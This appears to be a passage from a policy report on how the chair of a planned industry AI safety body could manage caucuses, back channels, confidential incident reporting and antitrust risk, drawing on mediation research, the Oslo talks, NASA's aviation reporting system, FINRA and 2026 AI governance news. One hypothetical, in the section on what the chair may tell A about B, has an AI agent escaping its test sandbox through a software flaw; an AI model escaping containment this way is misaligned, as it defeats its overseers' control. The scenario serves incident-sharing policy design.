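Pugwash took its name from the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. They came as individuals, discussed problems such as verifying a ban on nuclear tests, and could take ideas home to their governments. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, does not count unofficial talks like these as back channels, because the participants cannot make commitments for their leaders. He adds that secret unofficial talks can become a back channel once the participants receive an official mandate.

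Before their companies decide whether to stop a training run, engineers from A, B and C could work out how an outsider might check that it has stopped. The chair of the AI body should make clear whether anyone at the meeting speaks for their employer. If A mistakes an idea from one of B's engineers for an offer from B, and B then disowns it, both companies may feel that the chair misled them.

### Whether private meetings help

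Mediators in civil cases disagree about how much to keep the parties apart. In *The Initial Mediation Session*, Wissler and Hinshaw (2022) cite reports that joint opening sessions are in decline and that in some mediations the parties are never in the same room. They found little research to guide the debate.

In an early study of 49 community mediations, disputants in caucus (private meetings with the mediator) were less openly hostile and more willing to suggest solutions, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. They could also disparage the other party, who was not there to correct the facts. *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992) likewise found that disputants were more flexible and more indirectly hostile in caucus, but it found no link between caucusing and the likelihood or quality of agreement.

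When developer A gives the chair a private account of developer B, she needs to check it with B before relying on it. She can usually do this without naming A, by asking B about the facts instead of repeating the accusation.

Lorig Charkoudian led two larger studies for the Maryland courts. In one, *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Judiciary, 2016), researchers observed the mediators and parties in 116 cases in four places, mostly contract disputes, and surveyed the 269 participants before and after the session. Caucuses, the mediator's private meetings with one side, took up 8% of the time on average and 71% at most. Participants who spent more of the time in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator controlled the outcome, pressed them into solutions and kept issues from coming out. They were also less satisfied and more likely to return to court within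 a year to enforce the result.

The study found no statistically significant effect of caucus time on reaching agreement, but this does not rule out an effect. For each extra tenth of the session spent in caucus, the odds of agreement were about 26% lower, with a margin of error from 48% lower to 7% higher. Caucuses might therefore have hurt the chances of agreement considerably in these cases, but are unlikely to have helped much.

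Mediators may also separate people who are already getting on badly, in which case the quarrel would be wrongly attributed to the caucus. The researchers adjusted for signs of hostility, such as whether anyone had called the police before, but could not adjust for everything that leads a mediator to separate the parties. Follow-up data exist for only 114 of the 269 participants, which makes the long-term results less certain.

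The second study, Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, covered 135 cases and 270 participants. Like rival developers, separated parents have to keep dealing with each other. Participants who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe that they could work with the other parent.

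A chair could easily miss this second effect because her own ratings would be high. If A, B and C each trust her more and each other less, the body depends on her more every year. One contested action that damages her standing could then leave the members with nothing else to rely on.

Poitras trained 24 Quebec mediators to use the caucus in a more limited way, by holding an early private meeting with each party. Poitras found no rise in trust or in the agreement rate, which was 82% and 77% in the two periods before the training and 76% after it. Cases that settled took about 129 minutes instead of 150.

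The time saving is less certain than the article suggests. Poitras set a strict threshold for this test (a probability below 0.01 that chance would produce such a difference) because two people from the same mediation may have reported the same duration. He reports the probability as 0.005 in the text but 0.022 in the table. The table's figure fits the test statistic he reports and is too high to meet his threshold. He also trained all the mediators at the same time, so there was no untrained group to show how long cases would have taken that spring without the training.

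*Caucus with Care* (Swaab and Brett, 2007) examined private meetings held before mediation, using questionnaires that mediators filled in after 1,381 labour and family cases in the Netherlands. Settlement was more likely after such meetings, and personal conflict was lower. The meetings worked best when mediators used them to build trust. When mediators used them to push a settlement proposal, conflict was higher afterwards and settlement no more likely. A published summary reports no effect on how far the parties' goals clashed, but the paper's abstract claims that the meetings helped with this too. The mediators were assessing their own work, so the benefits may be smaller than they reported.

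Despite these weaknesses, the studies consistently suggest that the chair should hold short private meetings early, mainly to listen, and put her proposals to all the members together. She should be cautious about applying this to companies, since nearly everyone in the studies was an individual with one dispute. An executive in a private meeting also has to think about what colleagues and shareholders will say later.

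### What back channels gain and what they cost

A back channel differs from a caucus in that the other members do not know the meeting is taking place. Pruitt (2008) defines it as secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups, intended to help settle a conflict. Researchers have found back channels in labour disputes as well as wars. Wanis-St. John, who has mediated in companies and between teachers' unions and school boards, says leaders there use them for many of the same reasons as governments do.

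Wanis-St. John lists four kinds of uncertainty that back channels reduce:

- *The cost of starting.* Leaders can talk to an enemy without publicly dropping their demands. South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began secret talks with Nelson Mandela in 1985, while Mandela was a prisoner.
- *Spoilers.* People who want the talks to fail cannot attack talks that they do not know about.
- *The other side's priorities.* Each side can explore ideas that it would have to reject in public.
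- *The outcome.* If the talks fail, the leaders do not lose face.

His main case is the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). After two years of official talks in Washington had produced no agreement, a secret channel opened near Oslo in early 1993. By August, the two sides had used it to agree on mutual recognition and a plan for further talks. They kept using secret channels afterwards, including one that moved between cities and hotels for nine months in 1995.

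The people excluded from the secret talks responded in different ways. Israel's army was left out of the first Oslo talks and, according to a Palestinian negotiator, took a harder line in the next round. Settlers demonstrated at the hotel hosting official talks, and militants on both sides killed civilians. The Israeli negotiator Uri Savir admitted that secrecy had detached the negotiators from public opinion. An Israeli opposed to the peace process assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995. Binyamin Netanyahu, who won power in May 1996, suspended and renegotiated troop withdrawals Israel had already agreed to.

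Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels produce early breakthroughs and then diminishing returns. Excluded groups organise against the agreement, expect more secret talks and try to expose them. Leaders then face what he calls an implementation dilemma, because they lose the trust of the excluded groups if they carry out the deal and the trust of the other side if they do not. In a later article, Wanis-St. John (2008) observes that negotiators excluded political factions because they assumed the factions would get in the way. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations* adds that leaders may feel so safe in secret talks that they put off going public, although most agreements must become public before anyone can carry them out.

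One conflict cannot show how much of this came from secrecy. Many Israelis and Palestinians would have opposed any compromise, even one their leaders had reached openly. The early successes may also have come from the back-channel negotiators' authority, since they were closer to the top leaders than the official delegates were and had more freedom to make concessions. If authority mattered more than secrecy, a safety body could get much of the benefit by having chief executives meet with everyone's knowledge.

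Saeb Erekat, who negotiated for the PLO in both official and back-channel talks, favoured keeping talks away from the media. But he objected that when the Israelis disliked what they heard from him, they went to a colleague in the secret channel. Wanis-St. John calls this "channel shopping". A developer refused by the chair could do the same by trying her deputy. The body can prevent this by having one person keep track of every offer.

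If the chair of a body with three members, A, B and C, runs a secret channel between A and B, she excludes C, which appointed her and pays a third of her salary. If C finds out, it may wonder which of the official meetings it attended were for show. It could refuse to carry out whatever A and B agreed, tell the press, or open its own channel with B. The chair could defend herself better if C had always known that she held confidential talks with pairs of members and that it could ask for such talks too.

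Pruitt warns that agreements from secret talks can have too few supporters or avoid the main issues, but thinks leaders can prevent this by taking the time to build a broad coalition. Wanis-St. John similarly advises relying on secrecy early in negotiations and then gradually reducing it. Inside a company, the coalition would have to include the engineers and lawyers who will carry out the agreement. Otherwise, a chief executive might privately promise a pause without knowing that the release team has already signed contracts with customers.

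### Letting an outsider receive the reports

A safety body would also learn about incidents through private talks, and B will report few of them if it expects the chair to use its reports against it. American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington. Pilots from another airline had met the same danger weeks earlier and told their company, but there was no mechanism for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

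The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect such warnings, but it also punished pilots who broke the rules. A pilot who reported flying at the wrong altitude would be giving evidence to the agency that could suspend their licence. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, the agency recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. It asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run the system as an honest broker. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* states that NASA took over receiving the reports, analysing them and removing details that identified people. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

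A report goes through the system in several steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report with a name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read it, and may call the reporter to ask what happened.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, which the reporter can use to prove that the report was on time.
4. Analysts remove names and blur dates, times and other details that might reveal who was involved.
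5. NASA puts the stripped report in a database, and may send an alert about an urgent hazard.

Both rules and NASA's discretion protect reporters. Under the rules, the FAA may not ask for anything that might reveal a reporter's identity, and NASA may not hand it over. When someone reports within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation it discovers by other means, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was not deliberate and the person meets the other conditions. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

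Linda Connell, who directed the system for NASA, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the FAA's James Dow had insisted on strong immunity despite a "significant bureaucratic battle". She also stressed that the rules name NASA, not just a third party, as the recipient of the reports. A later FAA chief therefore could not quietly move them to an office that pilots trusted less.

Reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The increase is good evidence that people were willing to report, but it is little help in judging whether flying became safer, because the count can also rise when incidents do. According to the same article, confidentiality limits what the system can do with its alerts. Once NASA has removed the reporter's identity from a report, nobody can ask the reporter a new question.

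For an AI body, the most useful part of this design is the separation of two jobs. A chair who both receives confidential reports and publishes findings is doing NASA's job and the FAA's. In the invented case, this combination led to B's complaint that its candour had been turned against it. The body could pay an outside operator to receive the reports and let the chair investigate only with evidence she obtains in other ways. Paying the operator would not by itself undermine the separation, since the FAA funds the aviation system that NASA runs.

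Removing names protects a source much less well among three companies than among many thousands of pilots. Suppose the operator circulates an anonymous report of an incident at company B. A knows that the report is not its own, so it must come from B or C, and C can likewise narrow it down to A or B. If A and C talk, they can work out that it was B, so the operator should not promise B anonymity. The operator could make the source harder to identify by waiting to publish several reports together, or by bringing in smaller developers and cloud companies.

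### When a broker becomes the hub of a cartel

Competition law limits what the chair may pass between members, even if she protects their secrets. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and they can reach such an agreement without meeting. In a hub-and-spoke cartel, one party (the hub) makes arrangements with several competitors (the spokes), who understand that they are acting together. Lawyers call that understanding the rim. Without it, the hub has only separate deals with each competitor, which courts judge more leniently.

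Three American cases show how courts find a conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors. He asked them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents and stop showing the distributors' films in double bills. Each distributor risked losing business if it complied alone, and each could see from the names on the letter that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court accepted that they had conspired, although nobody had shown that they spoke to one another.

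In the *Toys "R" Us* case (2000), the retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling their best products to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers did not want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so Toys "R" Us assured each one that the others would go along. In the e-books case (2015), an appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five large publishers to raise prices. Apple had kept publishers informed about how many of the others were joining. In both cases the courts held the hub itself liable, meaning the company that passed information between the competitors.

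The retailer's assurances are uncomfortably similar to those a chair would give in the formal models, where she tells developer A that developer B will delay its release. Delaying a release also restricts what customers can buy. Unlike Apple, the chair would gain nothing from the delay, but her neutrality is a weak defence because the law mainly addresses the agreement between the competitors.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rival developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by American engineers that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Courts have been more willing to accept technical standards that leave companies free to compete, so a common format for incident reports carries much less legal risk than a shared release date.

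The usual safeguards address different parts of this risk:

- *Counsel.* A competition lawyer attends every meeting between members and stops any discussion that strays. The lawyer should also review what the chair plans to carry from one private meeting to the next, because the rim may form there.
- *Agendas and notes.* The chair circulates an agenda beforehand, keeps to it, and records what she passed on and to whom. A court can order the body to produce these notes, so members may speak less freely.
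- *Aggregated data.* An outsider collects sensitive figures and publishes only totals or averages.
- *Forbidden subjects.* Members do not discuss prices, customers or release dates, with each other or through the chair, unless they have legal cover.

Aggregation is another safeguard that works badly with three members. If A, B and C are told that they had an average of four incidents each, they know the total is twelve. If A had two, then B and C had ten between them, and A can work out B's figure if C has published its own. American guidance for health care once offered a safe harbour for data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, and three developers would have been too few to qualify under it.

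The best legal protection for a pause would be a statute that allows it or a regulator that orders it. The US Justice Department can also say in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan, though the letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing. The members should seek this protection before they need it, because a chair who needs a pause this week cannot wait months for lawyers to approve it.

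### What the chair may tell A about B

Suppose B is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes from its sandbox, a sealed computer environment, through a flaw in software that A and C also use. B tells the chair the same day. It also tells her which model was involved, how well the model did on hacking tests, that B will postpone the release by six weeks, and that one customer had early access. A urgently needs to know about the flaw, but the chair should never tell A those other details.

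| What the chair knows | May she tell A? | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw and how to fix it | Yes, at once | The same written notice to A and C |
| How the agent used the flaw | Enough for A to test its own systems | Technical note to security staff, after B has checked it for trade secrets |
| How serious the incident was | Yes | A level on a scale that the members fixed beforehand |
| That it happened at B | Only if B consents | Otherwise "a member" |
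| The model and its test results | No | None |
| The six-week delay | No, unless the members have legal cover | None |
| The customer with early access | No | B contacts the customer itself |

The chair sends the notice in writing so that neither company gets a hint the other doesn't. She does not telephone A first, even if A's head of safety is an old friend. A lawyer checks the wording, and B sees the notice before it goes out. Under a rule that all three companies accepted when they joined, B may correct the facts and remove trade secrets but may not delay the warning.

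Developer A will probably call the chair and ask whether developer B was involved. She has to refuse to answer, and to do so in the same way whether or not B was involved. If she said no whenever B wasn't involved, A would soon learn that a refusal meant yes. She should also tell B that A may guess anyway.

A may then ask whether B will delay its release, because A would then feel able to delay its own. The chair cannot answer this either, although an honest answer might lead both companies to be more careful. She can tell A what the flaw could do and leave A to decide alone whether its own model is safe to release. If the members already have legal cover for a pause, she can tell A and C only what that arrangement allows, for example that an inspector has confirmed every member is observing the pause.

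## The shared bodies of AI developers

AI developers already deal with several bodies that have something like a chair, and three of them are planning another. In most of these, nobody has yet had to keep a member's trust after publicly acting against that member's wishes. The independent chairs who drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI models have come closest, because one of the largest developers refused to sign their text.

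| Body | Who appoints the head and funds the work | What the head can do if a developer objects | Main test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably the founding companies | Undecided | None |
| White House Accord | The US president and government | Set dates and apply political pressure | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | Very little | No public ruling against a member |
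| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission | Publish a text that developers may refuse | Meta refused to sign |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government, with the backing of about 30 countries | Publish anyway | Disputes over how serious the risks are |
| METR (outside evaluator) | Its own board and donors | Depends on the terms of access | A report on an attack by OpenAI's agents |

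### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI has confirmed that work on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is under way. Nearly everything else known about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Many outlets have repeated the story, relying on the same sources. No established outlet had reported a launch by early December 2026.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays the functions that The Information described:

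- supporting outside groups that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

Defining the commitments would probably cause the most disputes. Suppose all three companies have promised to test new models "thoroughly", and the authority decides this means six weeks of outside testing. That ruling would go against a company that planned to release in four weeks, even though nobody has accused it of anything.

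A chair can't examine every incident that AI developers investigate. Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands. If there were 20,000 incidents, a reporting rule that covered one in 500 would give her 40 cases to consider, while one that covered one in 5,000 would give her four. The members would therefore settle much of what she could publish when they chose the reporting threshold.

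The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some in the group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. Fey and Ramsay's model is an argument for giving the authority its own tests. But two testers can reach different results, and a developer would then quote whichever suited it. CAISI and the authority could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what each will test for.

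The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be right. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. If that consensus has to include Meta and Nvidia, they can delay federal backing by continuing to object.

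### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-backed standards body in July and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its board has more governors from outside the industry than from within it, and it appoints the chief executive. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms.

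FINRA's chief executive does not personally decide who broke the rules. A disciplinary case goes through several hands:

1. FINRA's staff investigate. They can demand documents and testimony, and a firm that refuses risks suspension or expulsion.
2. If the firm does not settle, the staff bring a complaint before a panel, usually a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry.
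3. The losing side can appeal to a council inside FINRA that has more members from outside the industry than from within it.
4. The firm can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and after that to a federal court.

The W3C working group had no such separation of jobs and no independent appeal.

FINRA can impose fines because its members can't easily leave. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models, unless customers or insurers insisted on membership. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, so brokers don't have to rely on their competitors' good faith. FINRA's power is still limited. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling Alpine Securities in a fast-track proceeding before the SEC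 had reviewed the decision.

The AI authority could copy the outside majority without any new law. On a board of seven, with one seat for each of the three developers and four for outsiders, no company would have a veto and the three together could not outvote the outsiders. Choosing the four outsiders is the hard part. If the companies choose by majority, A and C can pick people whom B distrusts. If the choice has to be unanimous, each company can reject anyone who seems likely to rule against it, so the seats may go to people whom no company expects to do so.

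Congress could create a federal agency to supervise the authority, as the SEC supervises FINRA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to check the models, and the authority might seek to become one or to set their standards. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, leaving the authority less to do. Most of that Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills has passed, so a chair who takes office in early 2027 would probably have to begin without a federal regulator to back her.

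### The people considered for its posts

The names also come from The Information's unnamed sources.

| Post | Person | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan | Former venture capitalist and AI adviser to the Trump administration |
| Chief executive | Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state |
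| Chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and head of METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Adviser to CAISI and member of the OpenAI foundation's board |

ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the working group had not formally contacted some people on the list, and others may no longer be under consideration.

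Among the candidates for chief executive and chair, Krishnan and Friedberg have clearer ties to developers than Prabhakar and Rice. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Friedberg worked at Google early in his career. Current investments matter more than past jobs, so the members should ask about investments first. Krishnan and Prabhakar served presidents of different parties. A chief executive whom the White House trusts might win federal support for the authority, but could lose that advantage after an election.

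Christiano's ties show how hard it is to find someone who knows the field and is independent of everyone in it. He led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, later served as a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and then worked on safety at the government institute that became CAISI. Kydd's model of trust suggests that ties to several parties can help a mediator if she would hate to see any of them exploited. But Christiano also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he has a current duty to one member. Google and Anthropic might accept his past jobs once he disclosed them, but they would have good reason to ask him to leave the board before he advised on any finding about OpenAI.

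Barnes has also worked at OpenAI, but her current post at METR could create a separate conflict of interest. If METR tests models under the authority's standards, she would be advising on rules that affect her own organisation's work. She would have to leave METR or stay out of decisions about evaluators.

People outside the three companies may distrust an adviser for reasons unrelated to ties with developers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump officials were suspicious of the groups best suited to evaluate models because many had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development, so an evaluator who takes no money from developers can still look partisan to a government that wants faster progress.

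The adviser's views will matter a great deal if the chair is a diplomat or an investor. Rice could run a difficult meeting, but she would need an adviser to tell her whether a developer's safeguards worked. A member that disliked a finding would attack the adviser's history rather than hers. The authority could give her two advisers with different ties and publish any disagreement they have about the evidence.

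### Objections from companies outside the plan

The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, called the dominant American labs a "cartel". Yet Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signers promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and develop common technical standards. Cohere's complaint therefore seems to be about who writes the rules rather than about common standards as such. Google and Meta did not sign, which suggests that no group yet includes all the companies a chair would need.

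Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should ensure its own products are safe. He nevertheless signed the White House Accord, whose signers promised to meet regularly to set standards. He called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer meetings called by the government to a body designed by three of his competitors.

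The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. This partly answers the objection that the authority would burden small companies, but not the objection that its founders would write the rules before others had to follow them.

Small developers worry about the burden because the same expense takes a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical audit that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. A rule that treats all companies identically can therefore still drive the smallest out of the market. The authority could reduce the harm by basing its charges on revenue, or by giving non-member companies some votes on the thresholds.

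Critics of self-regulation object even to a well-run body. Stan reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a "recipe for disaster" in response to the White House Accord, according to Alaska Native News. A person who had worked with the industry's existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations without solving the underlying problem.

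The developers' best reply is that they can start with voluntary standards before Congress acts. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is reasonable, but it does not show that a chair appointed by the companies would rule against one of them. Only her decisions could persuade the critics that she would.

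### The White House as a rival convener

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Accord calls on each company to:

- monitor its own models
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- hire an outside auditor
- have independent directors review the results

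The signers also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry, and suggested a committee of about ten people, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In October, Gizmodo reported, he chose Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC, to lead the government's new task force. The companies do not pay Clayton and cannot dismiss him, so he is more independent of them than a chair they hired would be. But he depends on a president who has called warnings that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", and a developer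 that wanted stricter limits might doubt that he could recommend them.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first meeting of its committee of independent directors, as CNA reported. It is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time than whether the auditor is any good. The Standards Authority is supposed to set qualifications for auditors, but if it starts in early 2027, the companies will already have chosen their auditors. A chair who later found one of them unqualified would be criticising a member's choice, which would be more contentious than setting the qualifications first.

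The White House also issued the public account of the December meeting, in which it stated that members of the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. In the same week, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to improve cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. The two statements may be consistent, since a danger that is years away can still call for work now. But a government has its own reasons to calm the public, and a company that sees the government's view attributed to it may say less at the next meeting. A neutral chair could avoid this by letting the members correct her summary before publication.

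The government has more influence over developers than a private chair would. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing plan would in effect formalise what the administration already does. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House gathered the leading companies to agree on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were secret. Denmark made a similar mistake before the Copenhagen conference by showing its text to selected governments, although the White House, unlike Denmark, does not need the agreement of those it left out.

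A developer that dislikes the answer it gets from either the Standards Authority or the White House could take the question to the other. This is the "channel shopping" that Erekat complained of in the talks between Israel and the PLO. The two bodies could limit it by deciding which of them handles each subject. Otherwise, Meta could cite its compliance with the Accord as a reason to ignore the authority.

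On 4 December, King Charles III hosted executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, as reported in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). No developer pays him or competes with him, and his invitations are hard to refuse. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the principles are not designed to shape regulation. He can bring rivals together partly because he will not rule against any of them, whereas the chair of a safety body would need both to bring them together and to rule against them.

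### The antitrust suit and the Accord

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

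The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a statement signed in July by senior employees of several labs. It asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development and mentioned the pressure on companies not to slow down alone.

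The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to each company deciding by itself to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their main argument, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against engineers who had banned competitive bidding makes this a serious argument.

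In the companies' defense, American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, which should help them defend the July statement. Public approval of an essay is also weaker evidence of an agreement than a promise to delay a particular model. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that the companies agreed to do something and that this harmed subscribers. None of this would protect a chair who later arranged matching delays in private, because she could become the hub of a cartel.

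Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating between the labs, or could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Center for AI Safety suggests, though not as a legal opinion, that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might work as that waiver, and that this could be the Accord's most important effect.

This is doubtful because the Accord has no legal force, came after the suit, and its promise to meet does not mention a slowdown. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known of and approved their plan to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. The Accord may make the Justice Department less likely to sue over meetings about safety standards, but it does not stop customers from suing.

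The Accord helps most where the legal risk was already low. Companies that meet to agree on how to describe an incident can cite its language on standards and best practices. That language would help them much less if they agreed to hold their next models for three months, and the Accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" could even count against them. A chair should therefore not tell a developer that the White House has made a joint pause legal.

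### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The companies fund it and oversee it through their representatives. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He was independent of any single company but still depended on the members as a group.

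The Forum publishes guidance, pays for research and brings the companies' safety staff together. In 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their systems, threats and worrying capabilities. With six members, an anonymous warning is somewhat harder to trace than it would be with three, because a company that reads it has five possible sources to consider instead of two.

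The Forum's record shows that rivals will share some safety information through an office they control. It provides little evidence about contested actions, because the executive director has not publicly ruled against a member. Outsiders cannot tell how often he has privately persuaded a company to do something it disliked. He also has so little power that he has few occasions to lose a member's trust, so a good relationship with all six companies would not prove that a stronger chair could maintain good relationships with them.

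Three of the Forum's members are now planning a separate body, the Standards Authority, which 李 describes as better able than the Forum to enforce standards and take part directly in testing. The founders may also have found it easier to agree without Meta, whose chief executive opposes joint standards. If so, the new chair will find her first members easier to work with than those who join later.

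### Independent chairs for the European code

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. In September 2024, the European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics or researchers, to lead the drafting. It looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of nationalities and genders. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

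The chairs heard comments and wrote the text, and they could keep a provision that a company disliked because they did not need every developer's agreement. A company could then refuse to sign, but unlike the advertisers who left the W3C group, it would still have to obey a law, the AI Act, and show by other means that it did.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access. They reported that the companies had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. The AI Act does give developers a special position, since it allows the AI Office to invite them to help draw up the code, while civil society groups and academics may "support the process". The chairs also needed information that developers had about their models. But the meetings let companies argue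 against a provision when their critics were not there to answer.

Changes to the drafts made the critics more suspicious. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to a list of those they might consider. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process in protest at the code's treatment of information risks. The chairs may have weakened the text because the companies pressed them to, or because they concluded that the law did not require more. A public list of the reasons for each change and the meetings where it was proposed would have helped outsiders tell which.

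Some developers still thought the code went too far. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The W3C group's critics shared a complaint about procedure, but the code's critics disagreed with each other. Campaigners thought the code was too weak and Meta thought it was too strong, so their complaints are little evidence of whether the chairs were fair.

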